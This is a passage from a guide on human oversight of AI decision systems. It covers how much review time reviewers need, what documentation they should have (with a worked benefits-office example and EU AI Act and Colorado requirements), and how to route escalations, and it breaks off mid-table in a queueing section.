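Extra time is worth most to people who start by thinking for themselves. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents of mixed reliability and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use an AI chatbot in the first third of that time, throughout, in the last third, or not at all. The scores for their essays, which mainly counted valid arguments, were:

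| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

An extra 20 minutes helped people who got the chatbot late three to five times as much as those who had it from the start. Having the chatbot early helped people who had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes those who got it late did better. The pairwise differences between groups at 30 minutes were not statistically significant, but the difference in how much each group gained from the extra time was. Writing an essay is a different job from checking a recommendation, but the result suggests that an office which gives its reviewers 12 minutes and puts the AI's answer at the top of the screen may gain little from the time it pays for. It could show the payslips first, ask for the reviewer's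 own figure and only then reveal the recommendation. For work that is not urgent, the EDPS suggests a similar arrangement, in which reviewers record a decision before they see the system's.

Participants' scores differed between the conditions, but their ratings of their own critical thinking barely changed. Asking reviewers whether they have enough time is therefore a poor substitute for checking their work.

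Two earlier experiments seem to contradict each other about how extra time affects people's use of AI. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who had longer to consider an AI's suggestion were more likely to follow it. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, offer an explanation based on when people saw the AI's output. Cao's participants had already given their own answer, while Rastogi's saw the prediction at the start. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed close to their starting point, and extra time let them move away from it. On this view, extra time makes reviewers more willing to reconsider, but not more sceptical of the AI in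 particular.

More review time can also have a drawback. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on diagnosis with AI support, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower decisions may partly reflect the person or the difficulty of the case. This tradeoff would usually be worthwhile for an office where wrong refusals do more harm than wrong overrides.

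Some reviewers benefit more than others. In the alien experiment, most people who relied heavily on the AI in the first half of the session did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first, which slowed them down. People who relied on the AI less scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits the pathology study, in which more experienced experts relied less on the AI. If the benefits office can add review time only in some places, new reviewers and difficult claims are the best candidates.

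In an emergency, reviewers can't be given more time. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 trauma clinicians to decide, in a limited time, whether each of 12 simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians who saw a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation decided correctly more often than those with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The support did not slow them down. Seeing the summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. The recommendation came at the end, when many clinicians had already made up their minds, so it served as a second opinion.

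Extra time is useless to a reviewer who lacks the facts, for instance when the payslips are not on the file.

### Review in seconds

The best-known case of very fast review comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Its PxDx system compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two didn't match. A company doctor could then reject those claims without opening the patient's file. In 2023 ProPublica reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours.

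Cigna objected to the reporting, saying among other things that these were refusals to pay, not refusals of care. ProPublica pointed out that the article had said the same. Cigna said it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators. A committee of the US House of Representatives questioned the company about the system that year.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny claims. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let them try again with more facts, according to Bloomberg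 Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

The judge later ruled that some claims came too late and that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Only two plaintiffs remained when the two sides asked for more time in August 2026, in the joint stipulation *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026). Three years after the suit began, the parties were still collecting evidence, and the court had not decided whether the suit could proceed on behalf of other patients or whether a 1.2-second look counts as a doctor's review.

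California's legislature acted sooner, passing SB 1120 in 2024. The law lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary, so an AI tool may not do it alone. But Cigna's doctors did sign the denials, so a rule that covered only who decides, and not how they decide, would still allow the same practice.

Content moderators also have only seconds for each decision. At ten seconds a post, a moderator with 288 minutes of reviewing time would see 1,728 posts a day. A few seconds is enough for many posts but far too short for those that involve irony, a local dispute or a language the moderator only partly knows, so sorting by difficulty matters even more here than in the benefits office.

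Moderators should also have fewer usable minutes, because they look at distressing material. The EDPS lists stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours as the basis of effective oversight, and notes that moderators' employers often fail to provide them. If counselling and recovery breaks reduced a moderator's usable time from 360 minutes a day to 240, the company would need 50% more moderators. A company that leaves this time out of its plan saves money but harms its moderators' health, and probably their judgement too. Moderators formed a global alliance in April 2025 to demand safer conditions.

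### What uses up the time

An organisation can hire enough reviewers and still leave them too little time for each file by setting a daily target. If the benefits office employed 17 reviewers but expected each of them to close 50 files a day, they would have 5.8 minutes per file, the same as a team of eight. They would also finish the day's 400 refusals by early afternoon, and a manager might conclude that the office was overstaffed.

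Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, set targets of this kind for debt notices. In the EDPS's account, the staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so. Hiring more of them would not have helped while management kept setting targets for notices. A better target would measure how many errors reviewers catch, for instance by adding cases to the queue that the organisation knows are wrong (seeded errors).

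A company's interests can influence reviewers even when the company sets no targets. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment with 1,400 professionals, some saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they favoured their company's interests even when the company had not stated them. The experiment was not about time pressure, but it suggests a limit to what more time can achieve. A lender's reviewer with ten spare minutes may spend them looking for reasons to protect the lender. Managers need to tell reviewers, sincerely, which errors they most want found.

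Reviewers become less effective as they tire. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is for watching a quiet display, and opening payslips is more active work, so the limit does not directly apply to the benefits office. But errors are rare there too. With 17 reviewers and 20 wrong refusals a day, each reviewer sees about one wrong refusal among some 24 files. As Naito notes, people miss rare errors disproportionately often. The last few files of the afternoon probably get less attention than the first few of the morning, even if reviewers spend the same time on them. The office could counter this with little effort by mixing review with other work and spreading hard cases over the day.

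Research on work design, the study of how jobs are organised and how that affects workers, helps explain how reviewers spend their time. In the grading workshops, Faas and colleagues found that participants preferred not to check every answer. Some used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, some concentrated on borderline grades, and others chose the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This last approach would leave the difficult tests unchecked. The researchers connect these preferences to a model of good work with five parts: stimulation, mastery, autonomy, contact with other people and tolerable demands. Staffing to the formula provides only tolerable demands. The benefits office could support the other four by letting reviewers choose the order of their cases, telling them later whether their overrides were right, and setting aside time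 to discuss hard claims with colleagues.

Reviewers can also use AI to do their reviews for them. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a September report by 404 Media about contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its chatbot's answers. Several lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work. Time logs would not have revealed the problem, since a grader can leave a file open while AI does the grading.

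### The cost of time, and the choice to review less

The obvious objection is the expense. The benefits office bought its system to save work, and now needs 17 people to check its output. An office with eight reviewers would have to add nine, which would cost €2,070 a day if each reviewer costs €230 a day.

The value of that spending depends on how many more errors reviewers catch when they have more time, which each organisation has to measure. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong refusals when they spend 12 minutes on each case and half when they spend 5.8 minutes. The larger team then finds 18 of the day's 20 errors and the smaller one finds 10, so each additional error found costs about €260. A claimant who wrongly loses a month's benefit may well lose more than that, and an appeal also costs the office money. The system still saves work on the 600 approvals, which nobody reviews.

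The patent office is a rare case where someone has estimated both the cost of more review time and the savings from it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for AI-written drafts. Reviewers who trusted the AI too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors they let through added 135 minutes of work later. The 135 minutes depends on the experiment's assumption that each missed defect takes 600 minutes to repair. If each repair took less than about 95 minutes, the lighter checking would have saved time overall. Long reviews are therefore not justified when errors are reversible and quick to repair.

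An organisation that cannot pay for more reviewers can have its existing reviewers check fewer cases properly. Eight reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of 192 refusals. On the detection rates above, they would find about nine errors if they chose the 192 at random, compared with about ten if they rushed through all 400. If they instead took all 40 refusals of people paid weekly and 152 of the others, they would find about 14. Careful review of fewer cases is therefore better only if the office has some idea which cases are likely to be wrong, and recurring errors are one of the best sources of that knowledge.

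*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of reaching the same target for fewer payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. One used ordinary checks ranked by risk, and the other combined ordinary checks with a review of errors flagged by an AI system. The ordinary approach cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined one when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when each took 10 minutes. Making the checks four times as long therefore reduced the combined approach's advantage by only about half. These costs are simulated and depend on how well the AI finds errors, but they are a reason to cut badly chosen cases before cutting the time spent on each case.

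The law limits this strategy for the benefits office, because refusing the other 208 claims without review would make those decisions solely automated. The office could leave them undecided, but at 208 a day the backlog would pass 4,000 in 20 working days. For decisions like these, the only ways to cut volume are to have the system recommend fewer refusals or to use it for fewer kinds of claim. Organisations have more freedom where individual cases don't affect anyone's rights, and supervisors of AI agents can sort actions by risk.

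Better tools can also shorten reviews. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. The assistant cut review time by over 25% and raised accuracy by 6.0%. A 25% saving would bring the benefits office's average from 12 minutes to nine, and its team from 17 to 13. A screen that showed the payment dates next to the total might achieve part of that saving without AI, because reviewers would have less searching to do. The office would have to time careful reviews again before reducing the team, because reviewers also get faster when they trust a new tool too much.

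Finally, an organisation may want to stop reviewing some kinds of case. *Counting the Bandages* proposes that the organisation first decide what error rate *q* it could accept without review, then audit about 3/*q* cases of that kind and stop reviewing only if it finds no errors. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*q*. To accept an error rate of 0.5%, an organisation needs 600 clean audits. If the benefits office tried this on its 240 simple refusals a day, the audits would take 3,600 minutes, or 12.5 days of one reviewer's time, and passing would free five reviewers every day. The office would probably fail, because about 2% of its refusals outside the weekly-paid group are wrong. If the simple ones are no better than the rest, an auditor would expect to find the first error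 within about 50 files.

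## What documentation a reviewer needs and how to provide it

Extra review time only helps reviewers who know what to look for. A reviewer in the benefits office with 12 minutes and a full set of payslips can still confirm a wrong refusal if nobody has told them about the payday fault, because five payments of €300 do add up to €1,500.

### What a reviewer should be able to look up

| Information | Question it answers | In the benefits office | Who has it |
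|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Is this a job for the system at all? | It compares income with the limit and does not detect fraud | Provider |
| Known failures | Where does it tend to go wrong? | Weekly pay in months with five paydays | Provider and deployer |
| Error rates by group | How much checking does this case deserve? | 30% of refusals wrong for weekly pay in those months, about 2% for the rest | Provider and deployer |
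| Inputs used in this case | What is the recommendation based on? | Five payments totalling €1,500 | The system's logs |
| What the system did not see | What could change the answer? | The payment dates, and a letter from the employer | Deployer |
| Version and recent changes | Is the other information still true? | Version 4.2, installed on 3 March | Provider |
| Decision criteria | What do the rules require? | Average monthly income under €1,400 | Deployer |
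| Comparable past cases | How did colleagues settle this before? | Earlier claims with a fifth payday | Deployer |

The provider can supply only about half of this documentation, because it has never seen the office's claimants or its earlier decisions. The decision criteria are easy to forget because they concern the benefit, not the AI. But without a clear statement of the income rule, even a reviewer with a perfect description of the system can confirm only that its arithmetic is correct.

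Documentation should state the conditions under which each error rate applies. Someone paid weekly has five paydays in about four months of the year. The fault causes wrong refusals in those months and wrong approvals in the other eight, so an annual average error rate for weekly-paid claimants would make the system look safer than it is in a five-payday month.

Past cases also need care. If earlier reviewers confirmed refusals without opening the payslips, a search for similar claims will turn up those refusals. The office should give reviewers only properly checked cases as examples, such as those decided on appeal.

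### Telling people where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the "known failures" type of information. Their 225 participants used an AI system to help them spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some also saw short descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people catch more of the AI's errors where it was weak and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong.

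Reviewers may need practice as well as a written warning. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) presents a program that finds the kinds of case where people trust an AI too much or too little, and describes them in plain language. People who practised on examples of those cases became about 5% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in poor images. People who got the advice without the practice did worse than those who got neither. The training did not clearly help with a second task, answering questions with a chatbot. For the benefits office, the study suggests that each new reviewer should work through a few old five-payday claims, not just receive a memo about them.

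### Explanations can help or mislead

Many systems also explain individual outputs, for instance by listing the factors that mattered most or highlighting part of an image. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found no significant evidence that explanations improved how well people and AI performed together.

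Explanations also did little to help people working with an AI that had a systematic fault, like the one at the benefits office. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. It fell by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Most of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

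*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, but not when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

That condition probably accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies. "Income exceeds limit" explains the benefits system's recommendation but gives the reviewer nothing to check, while a list of five payments with their dates shows the mistake. The EDPS lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among its flawed assumptions, yet also recommends that systems explain their decisions. These positions are consistent if an explanation is useful only when the reviewer can test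 it against the evidence.

### Workers who lacked the information

EPV-R is a 20-item scale that police in Spain's Basque Country use to estimate the risk of severe violence against a partner. It adds up weighted answers and involves no machine learning, but it raises the same problem for the person who receives the result. Since 2010 the score has also gone to judges deciding on protective measures. *Judging the Algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) argues that these judges had too little training to interpret it. García Marcos is a judge who had to work with the scores.

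In the developers' validation study, the cut-off for high risk picked out only about half of the severe cases. A judge who knows this will not take a lower score as evidence that a woman is safe. The developers had published the scale and its error rates in a psychology journal, but this information was not in the court file. *Judging the Algorithm* draws on one judge's experience and does not measure how many rulings the score changed.

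Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that these workers also knew little about how the tool produced its scores. They developed their own theories, partly by guessing a family's score before looking at it.

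The workers still caught some of the tool's errors. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the allegations and the family's records. If an organisation can provide only one thing at first, it should probably be the evidence for each case rather than an explanation of the algorithm.

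### Where documents get lost

Information about a system may pass through several organisations before it reaches a reviewer. For example, one company trains a general model, another builds a benefits product on it, a contractor installs the product, the office's procurement team signs for it and a manager trains the reviewers.

Developers do not always provide the documentation a reviewer needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 descriptions of AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation far less often than the one on training. The companies behind the largest models have also become less open. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index's questions also changed.

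Other documents reach the deployer but not the reviewers. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes readiness checks at about a dozen organisations, many of which had assumed that the vendor's documents would cover their own processes. When Sharma asked for a list of AI systems, people named three or four, and then the human resources team mentioned a screening tool in pilot. Probably nobody had given that tool's reviewers any documents. Sharma advises companies on this for a living, so the sample isn't random and Sharma has a commercial interest in the subject, but a deployer can easily repeat the exercise.

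Configuration changes cause less visible gaps in the documentation. Suppose the provider's product can total income over any period, and the benefits office's contractor chose the calendar month. The provider's instructions may be accurate but omit the payday fault, because it comes from the contractor's setting. Whoever configures a system needs to add a page about what they changed and what they tested afterwards.

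### Article 13 of the AI Act

Article 13 covers the first step, from provider to deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

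The list includes performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which is open to argument. Including it seems clearly appropriate for a benefits system, but a provider that never tested weekly-paid claimants separately has no figure for them.

Instructions for use that lack detail also limit how well a deployer can monitor a system over time. As Sharma points out, the Act requires deployers to base their monitoring on those instructions.

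Article 13 takes effect at the same time as the deployers' duties, in December 2027 for benefits systems. It applies to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office with an older system could therefore wait years for compliant instructions unless it negotiates for them.

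### Colorado's rules on developers' documents

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it eight days before it became law, required developers to give deployers:

- the intended uses and the known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations, including when not to use the system
- instructions for use, monitoring and meaningful human review
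- the information deployers need for their notices to consumers.

That version's definition of meaningful human review also required the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and to have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of its inputs and the main factors behind it. Crenshaw's shorter account of the statute omits these requirements, so deployers should check the signed text for them.

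Under the attorney general's August draft of the rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, developers "should" explain how to review an output that influenced a specific decision and how to identify the main factors behind it. They should also explain how to monitor the system, including by collecting and analysing aggregate data where appropriate. Such data would reveal the payday fault. "Should" is weaker than the "must" that the draft uses for the statement of intended uses, and the adopted version may have changed these details.

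The draft also required what it called midstream developers, companies that build their products on someone else's covered system, to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. Its example is a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

This duty may achieve less than it appears to, because under the May text a developer owes documents only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed its system for consequential decisions, or did something similar. The maker of a general-purpose model may have done none of these things, and the midstream company would then have none of the maker's documents to pass on. The midstream company would still owe its customers documents about its own product, and would have to test the model to find its weaknesses.

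Neither law covers everything a reviewer needs:

| Information | AI Act, Article 13 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Required | Required, with known inappropriate uses |
| Known failures | Required | Required |
| Error rates by group | "When appropriate" | Not listed |
| Inputs used in this case | How to read the logs, where relevant | How to find the main factors (August draft) |
| What the system did not see | Not listed | Not listed |
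| Version and recent changes | Changes the provider planned in advance | Notice of material updates |
| Decision criteria, past cases | Not listed | Not listed |

Colorado's October draft also required deployers, when a consumer asks, to name the sources of the personal data a system used, and presumed that deployers know where their vendors get it. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with complicated supply chains and asked for categories such as "public records" instead. Categories may be enough for a consumer notice, but a reviewer often needs the actual source. For example, an income figure from an employer's tax return needs different checks from one taken from a blurred photo of a payslip.

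### When the provider refuses

Providers often cite trade secrets when they withhold documentation. Under the August draft, a Colorado developer could withhold only trade secrets and information that the law protects from disclosure. The developer had to state its legal authority for withholding anything and still meet the documentation duties without revealing the secret. A deployer can therefore ask in writing for the legal basis for the refusal and for a version of the documentation that omits the secret.

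It helps to ask the provider how the system behaves rather than how it is designed. A provider may have good reason to protect its source code, but a yes or no to "Does the system add up pay by calendar month?" is enough for the reviewer. That answer is hard to present as a trade secret because it describes what the customer bought.

European deployers can also cite their duty to explain decisions to the people affected. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a person in Austria who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the person could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. The ruling gives deployers no direct right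 against providers, but a deployer that has to explain its decisions has a strong reason not to buy a system whose provider won't explain it.

If the provider still refuses, the deployer can test the system, as long as the contract allows it. The benefits office could enter two invented claims from someone earning €300 a week, one for a month with four paydays and one for a month with five. If the system approves the first and refuses the second, the office has found the fault without seeing any code. Testing works less well for faults that nobody thought to look for, so the office should also check its past overrides for groups that appear too often.

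Otherwise, the deployer should limit the system to cases where reviewers can work out the answer themselves from the evidence, or stop using it. The Houston school district had to consider this after it used secret software to rate teachers and relied on the ratings in dismissing some of them. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

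### Three levels of access

Reviewers will not use information that takes too long to find. At two minutes a page, a 60-page file takes two hours to read, but a reviewer has 12 minutes for the whole case. The benefits office can solve this by keeping information at three levels.

Facts that differ from case to case belong on the screen beside the case. For a refusal, these are the payments with their dates, any documents the system did not read, the version number and a warning if a known failure might apply. The warning should appear only where it is relevant. A payday-error warning shown on all 400 refusals would be right 3% of the time, and reviewers would soon ignore it. If it were shown only on the 40 refusals of weekly-paid people, it would be right 30% of the time.

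Information that reviewers need often but can remember belongs on a one-page sheet. If a page takes three minutes to read, the office's 20 reviewers will spend a total of one hour reading each new edition.

The full file holds everything else, including the provider's instructions, test results, configuration notes, the change history and earlier versions of the sheet. It should also contain the records that Sharma finds missing in most organisations, such as who the reviewers are, what they may decide and when they should step in. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees what. Specialists and team leaders will use the file most, but any reviewer should be able to search it.

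The benefits office's sheet might read as follows:

| Income check, version 4.2 | Sheet last checked on 1 June |
|---|---|
| **What it does** | Adds up the pay dated in the calendar month and recommends refusal at €1,400 or more. |
| **What it ignores** | The number of paydays in the month, and letters from employers. |
| **The rule** | *Average* monthly income must be under €1,400. For weekly pay, multiply by 52 and divide by 12. Steady pay of €323 a week or less qualifies. |
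| **Months with five paydays** | It wrongly refuses people who earn €280 to €323 a week. Of 40 weekly-paid refusals a day, about 12 are wrong. |
| **Months with four paydays** | It wrongly approves people who earn €324 to €349 a week. |
| **Other refusals** | About 1 in 50 is wrong, for various reasons. |
| **Not tested** | Pay every two weeks. Work out the average yourself. |
| **Before you confirm a refusal** | Open the payslips, count the payments and check the dates. |
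| **Help** | Ask the team leader about the rule. Report repeated errors on the shared form. |
| **Different version on your screen?** | Do not rely on this sheet. Tell the team leader. |

The sheet gives exact pay ranges, which the office can work out from the €1,400 limit and also use to search its records for the affected claims. It leaves out training data and model design, because a reviewer doesn't need them to decide a claim. The sheet is a stopgap until someone fixes the calculation.

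### How documentation goes wrong

More detail can make reviewers worse at finding errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to take in. A reviewer whose screen shows 30 factors and their weights could miss the five payment dates as easily as if they had been left out.

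The AI Act requires providers to prepare detailed technical documentation for the authorities, separate from the instructions for deployers, and a provider may be tempted to copy the documentation into the instructions. An entry such as "95% accuracy on the validation set" helps an auditor judge whether the provider tested accuracy properly. But it does not help a reviewer assess a weekly-paid claimant's case, and it may make the reviewer less careful. The deployer should rewrite such figures as counts for the groups its reviewers see, as the sheet does with 12 in 40.

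Even a good sheet can mislead reviewers when the system changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the people using it less accurate if it introduces errors where they have learned to trust it. Suppose version 4.3 of the benefits system fixes the payday fault by multiplying the latest weekly payslip by 52/12. The system now gives most weekly-paid claimants the right answer but wrongly refuses someone who worked overtime last week, and reviewers who are still counting paydays will miss the error.

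Colorado's bill required developers to notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update. Changes to default settings counted as updates if they were likely to affect the output materially, but bug fixes that did not materially affect it were excluded. The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. It could give notice through release notes on a public website, as long as it told each deployer about them directly. The notice will probably go to whoever signed the contract, so the office needs to name someone to read it, correct the sheet and brief the reviewers before the new version goes live.

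Some providers run the system on their own servers and can change it overnight. An office using such a system can keep 20 invented claims with known answers and run them through it every Monday morning. If any recommendation differs from the week before, the office should check the sheet before reviewers rely on it again.

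## How a reviewer passes on a case they cannot settle

Some claims stay unclear even when the documents are accurate. Suppose a claimant earns €320 a week and gets a €200 bonus every December. Their income averages €1,387 a month without the bonus, which qualifies them, but €1,403 with the bonus spread over the year, which does not. The income rule doesn't cover bonuses. If each reviewer decides alone, some will pay such claimants and others will refuse them. Escalation takes the question to someone who can answer it for the whole office.

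### Four kinds of request

A reviewer who wants a second opinion asks a colleague to look at the case but still makes the decision. If the case needs a senior decision, the reviewer passes it to someone with more authority. A reviewer with a technical question asks someone who knows the system and uses the answer to decide the case. A reviewer can also ask for the system to be halted, which would affect every case it is still handling.

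The benefits office might set up its routes like this:

| Request | Example | Who receives it | Who decides the claim | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | A payslip is hard to read | Another reviewer | The first reviewer | Same day |
| Senior decision | The rule doesn't mention bonuses | Team leader | Team leader | Two working days |
| Technical question | The screen lists a payment that is on no payslip | Analyst who maintains the system | The reviewer | One working day |
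| Request to halt | The system starts refusing people who are plainly under the limit | Manager responsible for the system | Reviewers, by hand, if the manager agrees | One hour |

If an office sends all four to one inbox, requests to halt the system will wait behind questions about bonuses while the system keeps running. Team leaders will also spend time trying to read blurred payslips, which any colleague could do.

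A halt can be limited to the kinds of cases where errors recur. In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead responds to a pattern of errors by suspending the tool only for the affected conditions and then informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor. The benefits office could likewise stop using the system for people paid weekly. Reviewers already work out those claimants' income by hand when they check refusals, so the extra work would come from the approvals, which nobody reviews now.

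### Designing the route

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to set separate escalation paths and override procedures for each AI system involved in critical decisions. Gaube and colleagues' template lists "unclear escalation" among the risks of oversight itself.

The office should first list the situations that call for escalation. The EDPS's TechDispatch on human oversight notes that many organisations give no clear guidance on when to intervene, so staff don't know whether they may challenge the system at all. The list should name situations a reviewer can recognise quickly, such as when the rule does not cover the facts, two documents contradict each other, or the reviewer has spent twice the usual time on the claim without reaching an answer. Reviewers should also be free to escalate for reasons not on the list.

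Disagreement with the AI should not trigger escalation. A rule like Allegheny County's, which required a supervisor's approval for overrides, makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, so busy reviewers will agree more often. If the benefits office wants senior staff to look at some overrides, it should also send them a similar number of confirmed refusals.

Each kind of request needs one named recipient and a deputy, because two people who share a duty may each leave it to the other. The recipient must be able to do something the reviewer cannot, such as interpret the rule, read the system's logs or switch the system off. A team leader who can only forward the file just delays the case.

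The reviewer should send the file with a specific question, the relevant documents and a note of what they have already checked. If the file is just marked "please advise", the team leader has to repeat the review. When asking for a senior decision, the reviewer should also propose an answer, since checking a proposal is often quicker than answering an open question. If the reviewer wants a colleague's second opinion, it is better to withhold both the reviewer's answer and the AI's recommendation until the colleague has formed a view.

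Deadlines should depend on how much harm a delay would cause. A radiologist who suspects a bleed needs a phone number that someone answers within minutes, while a question about a bonus can wait a day or two. If the recipient misses the deadline, the case should move to the deputy automatically.

The office also has to decide what happens to the claim in the meantime. The AI's recommendation should never take effect just because nobody answered in time. Holding the claim open avoids that, but to a claimant with no income, a delay feels much like a refusal. Where the law allows, the office could make a provisional payment and say clearly that it may ask for the money back. Reclaiming money from poor people also causes hardship, so provisional payments suit claims that will probably succeed. An employer can keep considering a job applicant while someone settles the question. In each setting,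 the organisation should choose the interim outcome that is easier to undo.

Finally, whoever settles the case has to send the answer and the reason for it back to the reviewer who asked. If the team leader decides that bonuses count and tells only the claimant, the reviewer will either escalate the next bonus case or get it wrong. An answer that applies to other claims should also go on the one-page sheet that every reviewer uses.

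### How many senior staff the queue needs

Suppose reviewers refer 20 cases a day, or one refusal in 20, to a senior colleague, and each takes 30 minutes to decide. That is 10 hours of work a day. One senior with six usable hours clears 12 cases, so the backlog grows by eight a day. After three days it holds 24 cases, or two full days' work, and the office can no longer meet its two-day deadline. After 20 working days, 160 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 13 working days.

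Two seniors have 12 usable hours between them and are busy 83% of the time. They can keep up, but cases still wait, because some arrive while both are busy. The queueing formula for a lone reviewer also gives a single senior's average wait:

mean wait = handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of usable time that the cases fill. At 80% load, a 30-minute case waits two hours on average, and at 95% it waits 9.5 hours, more than a day and a half of a senior's usable time.

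The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that one person takes them in order, and that handling times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). It applies only if the load stays below 100%. If every case took exactly 30 minutes, the average wait would be half as long. If cases arrived in bursts, for instance just after payday, the wait would be longer.

With the matching formulas for teams that share a queue, the office can compare its options:

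| Arrangement | Work a day | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One senior, 20 cases | 10 hours | 167% | Grows every day |
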